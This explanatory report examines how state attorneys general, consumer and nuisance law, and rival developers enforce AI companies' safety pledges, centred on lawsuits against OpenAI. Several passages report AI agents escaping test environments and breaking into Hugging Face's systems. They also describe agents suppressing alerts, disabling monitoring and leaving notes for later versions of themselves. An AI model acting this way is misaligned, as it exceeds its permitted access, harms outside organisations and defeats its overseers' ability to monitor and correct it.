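Both sides of this dispute spent heavily ahead of the November 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a campaign fund that opposes state-by-state regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in funding commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the Seoul commitments, were linked to opposite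 sides of the campaign.

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress, as its first target. A campaign like this can punish a legislator for writing a safety law even if voters hardly think about AI, because the advertisements can attack him on any subject. His colleagues may still conclude that AI bills endanger their careers.

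Election results are a poor measure of this money's influence. AI seems to have decided few votes, so candidates supported by either fund could easily win or lose for other reasons. The money may have more influence before an election, when legislators decide whether to sponsor a bill or how much to weaken it. The threat of such spending did not stop New York and Illinois from enacting their laws, although New York's governor signed the state's law only after securing an agreement to weaken it.

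## State attorneys general and consumer-protection law

A state attorney general can sue an AI developer under laws that are decades old, without waiting for new legislation. Attorneys general are the states' chief legal officers, and voters elect them in 43 states. Every state has a consumer-protection law that forbids businesses, including AI developers, to mislead the public.

### How a broken promise becomes a lawsuit

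A **deception claim** is a legal claim that a company misled the public, including by saying it followed safety practices when it did not. Even if the company was free not to adopt a practice, customers are entitled to believe it when it says it has.

Zoom, the video-call company, told users that their calls had end-to-end encryption, so only the people on a call could decode them. No law required Zoom to offer this, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer regulator, alleged that Zoom kept keys that could have let it see the calls. Zoom settled in 2020 and agreed to run a security programme and let outsiders assess it.

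California makes a similar argument against OpenAI in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

| What the government has to show | Zoom | OpenAI, as California alleges |
|---|---|---|
| A public statement | Calls have end-to-end encryption | OpenAI tests experimental models under strict control and constant oversight |
| A practice that contradicts it | Zoom kept keys to the calls | OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment |
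| A tendency to mislead | Users would think that Zoom couldn't see their calls | Customers and the public would think that the tests were safe |
| A right to sue | The FTC enforces a federal ban on deceptive practices | The attorney general sues on behalf of the people of California |

An attorney general's right to sue is especially valuable when a broken promise has no obvious victim. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the attorney general only has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, not that a customer believed OpenAI and lost money. Since voters tightened the law in 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property.

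Four nonprofits are now testing that limit. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they argue that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have no realistic plan to prevent the harm their technology causes. The nonprofits will probably have to show that they spent staff time or money responding to the companies' conduct. California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss as an injury in 2023, in a doctors' association's lawsuit against an insurer. Even if they win a court order, the nonprofits can't collect civil penalties, which the law reserves for public officials.

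The Seoul commitments would be harder to enforce in this way than a statement like Zoom's. A company that missed the deadline for publishing a safety framework broke its word, but it didn't necessarily mislead anyone. A state would have a better case if the company's website still claimed it was following the commitments. The promise to hold back a dangerous model concerns future conduct, and courts are generally reluctant to call such a promise deceptive unless the company never meant to keep it. A claim about what a company already does, such as "we monitor every test", is much easier to disprove.

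### Public nuisance

A **public nuisance** is a legal wrong that interferes with the safety or rights of a community or many people. Typical examples are a blocked road and a factory whose fumes fill a town. A judge can order whoever is responsible to end the nuisance or pay to clean it up.

State enforcement suits diffuse harm because the state can add up many small injuries and sue once on everyone's behalf. In the earlier example, a developer's risky models cost each American about $3 a year, too little for anyone to hire a lawyer. A state also doesn't have to predict whose computers an AI agent will break into next. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. A hospital that strengthens its network against stray AI agents pays for that work even if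 none ever attacks.

The state still has to show that the interference is serious and unreasonable. California argues that the damage unsafe tests could do to companies, public bodies and anyone who goes online outweighs their value to society, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends beyond roads and fumes. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier, and they later settled for $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, holding that nuisance law does not cover the making and marketing of lawful products. California's case against OpenAI is closer to the factory example than either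 of these cases is, since it concerns what escaped from the company's tests rather than a product it sold.

### What OpenAI conceded in 2025

California and Delaware used charity law to obtain their most detailed safety promises from OpenAI. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in December 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control over the business. State attorneys general protect charitable assets on the public's behalf, since a charity meant to benefit humanity has no particular beneficiary who could easily sue. Delaware had authority because OpenAI is incorporated there, and California because the company is based in San Francisco.

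According to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had agreed to invest $40 billion in OpenAI, but half of that depended on OpenAI lifting a cap on investors' profits by early 2026. A delay could therefore have cost OpenAI $20 billion.

In April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, in a petition that the San Francisco Foundation published. OpenAI (2025) replied in a letter to Bonta that it had not breached any charitable trust and that the petitioners' arguments echoed those of its competitors. It had already announced that its nonprofit would keep control, a decision it attributed partly to talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

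Safety became more prominent in those talks after several deaths. In September 2025 Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, wrote to OpenAI about two ChatGPT users, a Connecticut man who had killed his mother and himself, and a 16-year-old Californian boy who had killed himself. They wrote that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that they would enforce it, according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025). The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) reports that Bonta left it to the company to decide how to make its product safer.

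The two attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025, after OpenAI had accepted several conditions:

- The nonprofit appoints the directors of the business and can remove them.
- When those directors decide a safety or security question, they must consider only OpenAI's mission and not its shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
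- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

The committee's power to halt a release goes further than the Seoul commitments, which let a company release any model it judges to be below its own threshold. But under these terms the attorneys general can't order a halt themselves and must rely on a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit. Most of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the board of the business when it restructured. Halting releases also wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the agents mostly ran on a model OpenAI hadn't released.

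Campaigners have since asked Bonta to revisit his agreement. The Economic Security Project wants him to evaluate, before OpenAI sells shares to the public, whether the company has kept its commitments and whether the nonprofit is independent enough. There is no public sign that he has reopened the agreement. His November 2026 lawsuit names the nonprofit as a defendant, but he brought it under consumer and nuisance law.

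### Florida's suit over ChatGPT

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on 1 June 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Attorney General James Uthmeier alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and got children addicted, while OpenAI advertised it as safe and reliable. When he announced the case, he also accused OpenAI of disregarding repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company.

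The suit has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida wants damages, a court order, the profits from the alleged misconduct and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

Florida quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", which a judge may dismiss as a general aspiration. It also quotes the company's assurances to parents about teenagers' use of ChatGPT, which are easier to test because they are more specific and Florida can compare them with what the product does. The state also complains that advertisements showed ChatGPT running a farm and managing people's health without disclosing that it makes mistakes.

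In September Uthmeier asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent approval. The request went well beyond anything in SB 53. If the judge granted it, a court in Highlands County, a rural area with about 100,000 people, would restrict model development at a company in San Francisco.

The request in Florida's September motion fits its case badly, because it concerns models that nobody in Florida has used, while the June complaint is about how ChatGPT treats its users. Judges normally limit an early order to the wrong that the plaintiff is likely to prove. As of December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled in Florida's favour on the motion.

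### California's suit over the escaped agents

California was the first state to sue specifically over the cyberattacks, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September 2026, and his office subpoenaed OpenAI. He sued on 16 November. Besides the nuisance claim, he alleges under the Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI made misleading statements about its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. California wants the court to order safer practices, impose penalties, and make OpenAI repay money and give up unlawfully gained profits.

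The deception claim depends on the difference between OpenAI's assurances and its conduct during testing. Bonta alleges that the company deliberately removed safeguards from the models it was testing and then for weeks missed evidence that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. Bonta also cites the company's own later report that agents inside OpenAI could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

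California does not appear to rest its case on a safety pledge. The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's nuisance statute, but not SB 53. In the introduction, Bonta accuses OpenAI of breaking "its own internal policies", but doesn't name its safety framework, the Seoul commitments or any other international promise. A breach of SB 53 could still support the suit, because the Unfair Competition Law also covers business practices that break other laws.

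Consumer law probably gave Bonta a broader case than SB 53 would have. He can use anything misleading that OpenAI told the public about its tests, including in a blog post, without proving that the company broke an ambiguous framework. He can also ask for changes to the company's practices and for its profits, whereas SB 53 provides for fines.

The investigation has already produced information that campaigners and researchers didn't have, including OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control. Nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks, and in OpenAI's figure an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website might count as much as the swarm that attacked Hugging Face.

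OpenAI answered Bonta's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to the complaint. The state accuses the company of repeatedly obstructing its investigation, Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. California also alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR. If the case survives OpenAI's first objections, the state can demand more documents and question managers under oath.

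OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and taken misbehaviour by its models seriously. It points to the technical and independent reports it published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that act against instructions. OpenAI's complaint that the suit singles it out looks weaker because Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. A company also can't usually escape a deception claim by showing that its rivals did the same thing. No court appears to have ruled on California's allegations as of December 2026.

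### Two hundred thousand dollars or twenty-two billion

California asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends almost entirely on what counts as a violation. The arithmetic below is for one defendant and is not the state's claim.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Penalty at $2,500 each |
|---|---|---|
| A loss of control that OpenAI admitted | 80 | $200,000 |
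| An agent that took part in the Hugging Face attack | About 700 | $1.75 million |
| A Californian who used ChatGPT each week, by OpenAI's 2025 figure | 9 million | $22.5 billion |

The lowest total is a fifth of the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53. The highest would hurt even OpenAI, which is worth more than $850 billion according to Florida's complaint. But to justify that total, California would have to persuade a judge that OpenAI's statements about testing misled all its weekly users in the state, most of whom have probably never read them.

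California's courts have accepted large counts of violations before. In 2022 an appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for misleading doctors and patients about pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted each brochure, leaflet or other communication as a separate violation and charged $1,250 for each. Under that approach, California would need to show how many people received OpenAI's misleading statements. When setting penalties, judges also consider how serious the misconduct was, how long it lasted, whether it was deliberate and how much the company can afford.

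A court order might hurt OpenAI more than the fine. If OpenAI had to stop testing powerful agents until it could contain them, it could fall months behind its competitors.

### Victims first

Attorneys general first focused on harm to children. In August 2025, California Attorney General Bonta and 44 other attorneys general wrote to 12 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, after reports of sexual conversations between chatbots and children. They warned that the companies had legal obligations to children as consumers, according to *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*, from Bonta's office.

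By November 2026 at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, the Associated Press reports. They allege that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or others. OpenAI responded in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. The Canadian province of British Columbia has also sued, accusing OpenAI of failing to report a school shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*.

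The Hugging Face attack gave attorneys general a case with a corporate victim. The August letter from the 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its records and stop its risky tests, and it demanded protection for whistleblowers. It lists 11 kinds of material to keep, including employees' complaints about safeguards and any notes that agents had left for future versions of themselves (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The letter did not have the force of a court order, but a judge can punish a company that destroys evidence when it expects a lawsuit, so OpenAI had good reason to keep the documents.

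The 15 attorneys general wrote that OpenAI "may have violated" state and federal law, including consumer-protection and privacy statutes. They did not mention OpenAI's safety framework or its international pledges.

The FTC can bring deception claims nationally. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. If so, the FTC may have been an exception to the pattern of waiting for a known victim, though it had not publicly explained what prompted the inquiry.

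The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It has to obtain an order, and can then seek a fine if the company violates it. Facebook accepted a privacy order in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it. The FTC has also become less independent of the White House. In 2025 President Trump, who has tried to stop states from regulating AI, removed its two Democratic commissioners.

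Cases with identifiable victims have mostly come first, partly because chatbots harmed people before AI agents began breaking into computers. But The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, in which nobody claimed to have been harmed, has led to no known penalty. No attorney general appears to have sued a developer for breaking a Seoul commitment.

The restructuring agreements are the best evidence that a state can act before a disaster. OpenAI needed the attorneys general not to object to its restructuring, which let them ask for a committee with power over future models without proving that any existing model had hurt someone. Few other frontier developers are likely to give attorneys general the same opportunity, because most have never been charities.

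### Defences and political motives

OpenAI can defend itself by arguing that its statements were too vague to mislead anyone. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard's investors, who said its chief executive had broken the company's ethics code. The judges held that such a code mostly expresses aspirations. That was a securities case, but a court could say the same of many safety frameworks. Bonta would have a stronger case against concrete statements, such as a claim that people constantly monitored the tests.

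OpenAI might also argue that it was taking part in a public debate about AI, which the US Constitution protects more strongly than advertising. California's Supreme Court took a broad view of advertising in a 2002 ruling, after an activist sued Nike for allegedly lying about conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike had made the statements in press releases and letters, but the court held that consumer law could apply because they were likely to influence buyers. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision, then dismissed the case without settling the question.

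Attorneys general often have political reasons to bring a case. All 15 who signed the August 2026 letter were Republicans. Ken Paxton of Texas was running for the US Senate that year, and Alan Wilson of South Carolina and Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma had entered races for governor. Ambition can make attorneys general more active, but it also makes them more likely to pursue well-known companies over incidents that voters have heard of. OpenAI is therefore a likelier target than a smaller company that quietly failed to publish a framework.

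Bonta's incentives are more mixed. He sued 13 days after the November election, too late to win votes in it. California also has a lot to lose if AI companies leave. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. When Bonta approved OpenAI's restructuring, he welcomed the company's promise to stay in California.

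If California's officials became reluctant to act, another state could. Florida claims authority over OpenAI because millions of its residents use ChatGPT, although none of the companies that made the Seoul commitments has its headquarters there. But OpenAI could object that a Florida judge has no authority to regulate how it trains models in California. Suing Zhipu or another developer with few American customers or assets would be even harder, since a state might win a judgment it couldn't collect.

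Congress may find general consumer law harder to displace than SB 53. A federal law that cancelled state AI rules might well leave state fraud laws in place, since those apply to every business. Attorneys general could then punish false safety claims even if no state could require a safety framework.

State attorneys general would probably enforce AI safety pledges slowly. Mississippi sued the tobacco companies in 1994, and 46 states settled with them in 1998 for more than $200 billion over 25 years. A frontier developer may release several generations of models during a case that long, so an early court order would be more useful than a fine years later.

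### The risk that companies promise less

Deception law punishes companies for false statements but not for silence. Suppose two developers run the same unsafe test, and only one had published a promise to monitor it constantly. A state has a deception claim only against that developer, although both put the public at the same risk. A nuisance claim avoids this problem because it depends on what the company did.

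In response to the 2002 ruling, Nike withheld its next report on social responsibility and did not publish another until 2005. It settled the suit in 2003 for a modest $1.5 million, but campaigners lost several years of information.

AI developers could draw the same lesson from California's suit, which relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. In September 2026 OpenAI promised to report misbehaviour by its models "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint. Two months later the state used reports of that kind against it. Judges could reduce the danger by imposing smaller penalties on companies that promptly report failures. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework, so they can't stay completely silent.

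## Rival AI developers

Frontier developers can judge a competitor's safety claims better than most attorneys general can, because they run similar tests on similar models. They know roughly how long a serious test of biological weapons knowledge takes, so they may notice if a competitor releases a model too soon to have completed one. They can usually buy access to the model on the day it is released and test it themselves. They also hire one another's staff, although this can lead to lawsuits. xAI accused OpenAI of inducing one of its engineers to steal trade secrets, but a judge dismissed the case because xAI had not shown this, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

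Some breaches are easy enough to spot that any competitor could complain about them. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on The Midas Project's tracking of company policies, xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

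A competitor that finds a breach can expose it or copy it. Exposing it may win over customers and recruits who care about safety, but copying it saves the cost of the safeguard. A company that has already skipped the same safeguard also has good reason to keep quiet.

### When keeping a pledge pays

A simple repeated game shows when the fear that a rival will copy a breach is enough to make a company keep its promise. Suppose two developers have each promised to run an expensive safety test before every release. In each period, both earn *R* if both keep the promise and *P* if both break it. A developer that breaks it alone earns *T*, the highest of the three, because it reaches the market first. It weights the next period's earnings by *δ*, so if *δ* is 0.9, a dollar next period is worth 90 cents today.

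A breach stays hidden for *k* periods. Then the other developer finds out and stops testing too, and neither ever tests again. The developer that broke the promise earns *T* for *k* periods and *P* from then on, while one that keeps it earns *R* throughout. Over all periods, keeping the promise is worth *R* / (1 − *δ*), and breaking it is worth [*T*(1 − *δ^k*) + *Pδ^k*] / (1 − *δ*). Keeping it therefore pays when:

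*δ^k* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

With the invented values *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *δ* = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.5.

| Periods of secrecy (*k*) | *δ^k* | Value of breaking the pledge | Value of keeping it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 14.0 | 30 | Keep it |
| 3 | 0.73 | 20.8 | 30 | Keep it |
| 6 | 0.53 | 28.7 | 30 | Keep it |
| 7 | 0.48 | 30.9 | 30 | Break it |

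A developer still keeps the pledge if its competitor would take six periods to discover a breach, but not if it would take seven. Anyone who helps competitors discover breaches sooner can therefore get a developer to keep its pledge without fining it. The developer's patience matters as much as the delay. If *δ* falls to 0.7, the developer keeps the pledge only if its competitor would discover a breach after a single period.

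The model leaves out any prize for finishing first. A developer that expects to gain a permanent lead may not care what its competitors do afterwards. Even a temporary prize changes the result. If it raises *T* from 5 to 20, two periods of secrecy are enough to make cheating worthwhile.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a preprint from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that does include such a prize. Its two competitors also differ in how advanced they are, may lose control of their systems, and can't be sure that the prize exists. As the winner's potential gain grows, an agreement makes sense for both in fewer situations. In some cases, both would rather pause, but each fears that the other won't. In others, the leader pauses and the other rushes to catch up.

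Real developers also make mistakes, and there are more than two of them. In the simple game, one false suspicion would permanently end cooperation, and a company that never signed the pledge could disrupt it at any time. The threat to stop testing in retaliation may keep both companies to the pledge, but if one carries it out, the public faces two untested models instead of one. Criticising the competitor or taking it to court would be safer for the public.

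### Criticism from competitors

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's approach "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the missing report "reckless". Barak said he had been reluctant to comment because he worked for a competitor. xAI published a model card the following month, but the researchers' criticism may not have been the reason, since xAI was also facing criticism over Grok's antisemitic posts.

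Chief executives have tended to be more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) discussed at length the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and warned that a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. But he did not accuse OpenAI of breaking its safety framework, and he added that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. Anthropic had disclosed three break-ins by its own models six weeks earlier, so OpenAI could easily have answered harsher criticism by pointing to them.

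### Testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to inspecting each other in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. They relaxed some of the outside filters that would have interfered with the tests and published the results on 27 August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as or better than its own models. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were sometimes too willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at deciding whose instructions took priority and at avoiding false statements. They did less well against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They did especially well on some tests for scheming and especially badly on others. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI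 Models*, both companies' models also had some tendency to flatter users.

The results have some credibility because Anthropic had a commercial reason not to praise its competitor's models. But customers were already using the models tested, and each company could reply that its latest model was better. Neither company checked whether the other had kept its promises.

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) says accountability requires that outsiders can see what an organisation does, and that a competent body can make it explain itself and impose consequences. The exchange let each company see some of what the other's models did, but neither had to answer to anyone for the results. Rost compares six ways of governing AI and judges the developers' voluntary commitments to have the weakest design.

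A company can also deny a competitor access to its models. In early August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, saying OpenAI's staff had broken Anthropic's terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests, but this was voluntary.

The Frontier Model Forum could make it routine for rival AI developers to share safety information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the members agreed to tell one another about threats, weaknesses and worrying capabilities. But the members fund the forum, and it does not appear to have publicly accused any of them of breaking a pledge.

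### Suing a competitor

The Lanham Act, a US federal law on trademarks and advertising, lets competitors sue over false statements of fact in a company's advertising, a right that watchdog groups and customers lack. The Supreme Court ruled in Lexmark v. Static Control (2014) that a company suing under the act must have lost sales or suffered harm to its reputation as a direct result of the deception.

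If a developer falsely advertises that outside experts tested its model before release, and a hospital chain chooses the model for that reason, a competitor that lost the contract would probably have standing to sue. The competitor could ask a judge to stop the advertisement and award damages, which the judge can raise to as much as three times the competitor's loss. Its case would be much weaker if the hospital chain had chosen on price, or if the false statement appeared only in a policy document that no customer had read.

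California's Unfair Competition Law is less useful to competitors. A company must have lost money or property to sue, and even then it can obtain only a court order or the return of money the defendant took from it. It can't claim damages for lost sales.

No frontier developer appears to have sued another for falsely claiming to follow a safety pledge. One deterrent is that the defendant can demand the plaintiff's internal documents. Few developers would want a competitor's lawyers to read about how they made their safety decisions.

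### Musk's case against OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is the most prominent by a competitor over a broken promise, although he sued as a former donor. Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million and left in 2018. He founded xAI in 2023 and sued OpenAI the next year, alleging that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, had broken their promise to keep it a charity.

Musk asked the court to remove both men and undo the restructuring that two attorneys general had let OpenAI complete in 2025. He also wanted more than $130 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

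Elon Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI on 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland. The nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. California allows three years to sue over a charitable trust and two over unjust enrichment. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* notes that the jury therefore never considered whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that the jury's finding was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted it and dismissed his claims.

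Musk said he would appeal. The judge suggested that this would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact about when Musk knew of the alleged breach.

OpenAI's lawyer called Musk's suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". A court can enforce a promise whatever the plaintiff's motives are, but OpenAI could easily answer the suit in public by pointing to Musk's. His case also shows the risk of waiting to sue. The jury found that he had known as early as 2021, two years before he founded xAI, about the conduct he complained of.

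The trial did make public hundreds of pages of private emails, messages and meeting notes that others could use as evidence. Before the verdict, campaigners cited some of these documents when they asked California's attorney general to revisit his agreement with OpenAI. The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) argues that text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives cast doubt on the independence of OpenAI's board.

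### Permission to follow a competitor

Some developers have reserved the right to lower their standards if a competitor's are lower. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it reduce its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic had put a similar clause in its policy in 2024. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that some of its own precautions might depend on whether other developers adopted them.

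The argument for these clauses is that restraint by one company achieves less once a competitor has released something just as dangerous. But the clauses let the least careful developer set the standard for the others, and each company decides for itself when a competitor has fallen short. OpenAI must announce the change, which is a useful check because using the clause would amount to publicly accusing a competitor. None of the three companies appears to have announced using such a clause.

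Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. If Anthropic had found that a model crossed a threshold, the policy could have forced it into a ruinous delay while others kept building. Karnofsky did not believe the company had made any unreasonable judgments as a result of the pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Time that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

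Karnofsky's explanation is a reasonable defence of the change, since a company that expects to ignore its own warnings has a reason to avoid issuing them. But it also shows that a pledge means little if it holds only until keeping it becomes expensive. Kaplan was describing the loss to a company that keeps its word while its competitors don't, which the simple game leaves out. The Seoul signatories had never agreed on a common threshold, so Anthropic could not count on its competitors to stop when it did.

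California could do little about the change because Anthropic's promise to pause was in its voluntary policy, not in the framework the state enforces. Gallagher found that Anthropic published this much thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53 just before the law took effect. It defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

### Did the companies let evaluators in?

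In his September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed that all frontier developers slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He wanted each to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and study how it trained its models. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not anyone else did.

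Amodei hoped that competitors would copy Anthropic's safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of these practices attracted them. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. This is plausible because developers compete fiercely for researchers, but he has an interest in believing it.

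Altman promised that OpenAI would also adopt evaluators with employee-like access. Musk endorsed Amodei's call for the AI industry to slow down, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Anthropic has largely carried out its promise. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its assessments without prior approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of how it builds its models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR can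 say so publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was less convincing. In September it named Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already had a joint business group. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and admits that the industry has no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how to pay them. Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should serve as an embedded evaluator for a developer with which they have other significant business.

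OpenAI has carried out only part of its promise. On 16 November it signed agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | What Amodei proposed and Altman promised to match | Anthropic's agreement with METR | OpenAI's four agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's | Broadly that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, records and staff |
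| Main subject | The whole company, including whether it keeps its safety commitments | Models, safety practices and risk management | Specific questions, such as whether models might secretly work against OpenAI |
| Publication | Evaluators report incidents | No prior approval, but limited redactions | Varies. Apollo will publish two reports; Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI. |

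Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, and Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most important omission for enforcing pledges.

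OpenAI also kept considerable control over what the evaluators can learn. In many cases it can approve the members of the outside team and choose which OpenAI employees they speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But OpenAI can't demand that Apollo remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

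Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the agreements a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week there he had seen outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. The three may hold a grudge, but the published terms support their main point.

OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and says they support its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord does not require employee-like access, so OpenAI can satisfy it with less access than Altman promised in September to match.

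Amodei also announced in November that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes the announcement and accuses him of seeking rules that favour his own company. Competitors can't easily verify such a delay, but METR's staff could now check it at Anthropic.

### Why developers can't simply agree to slow down

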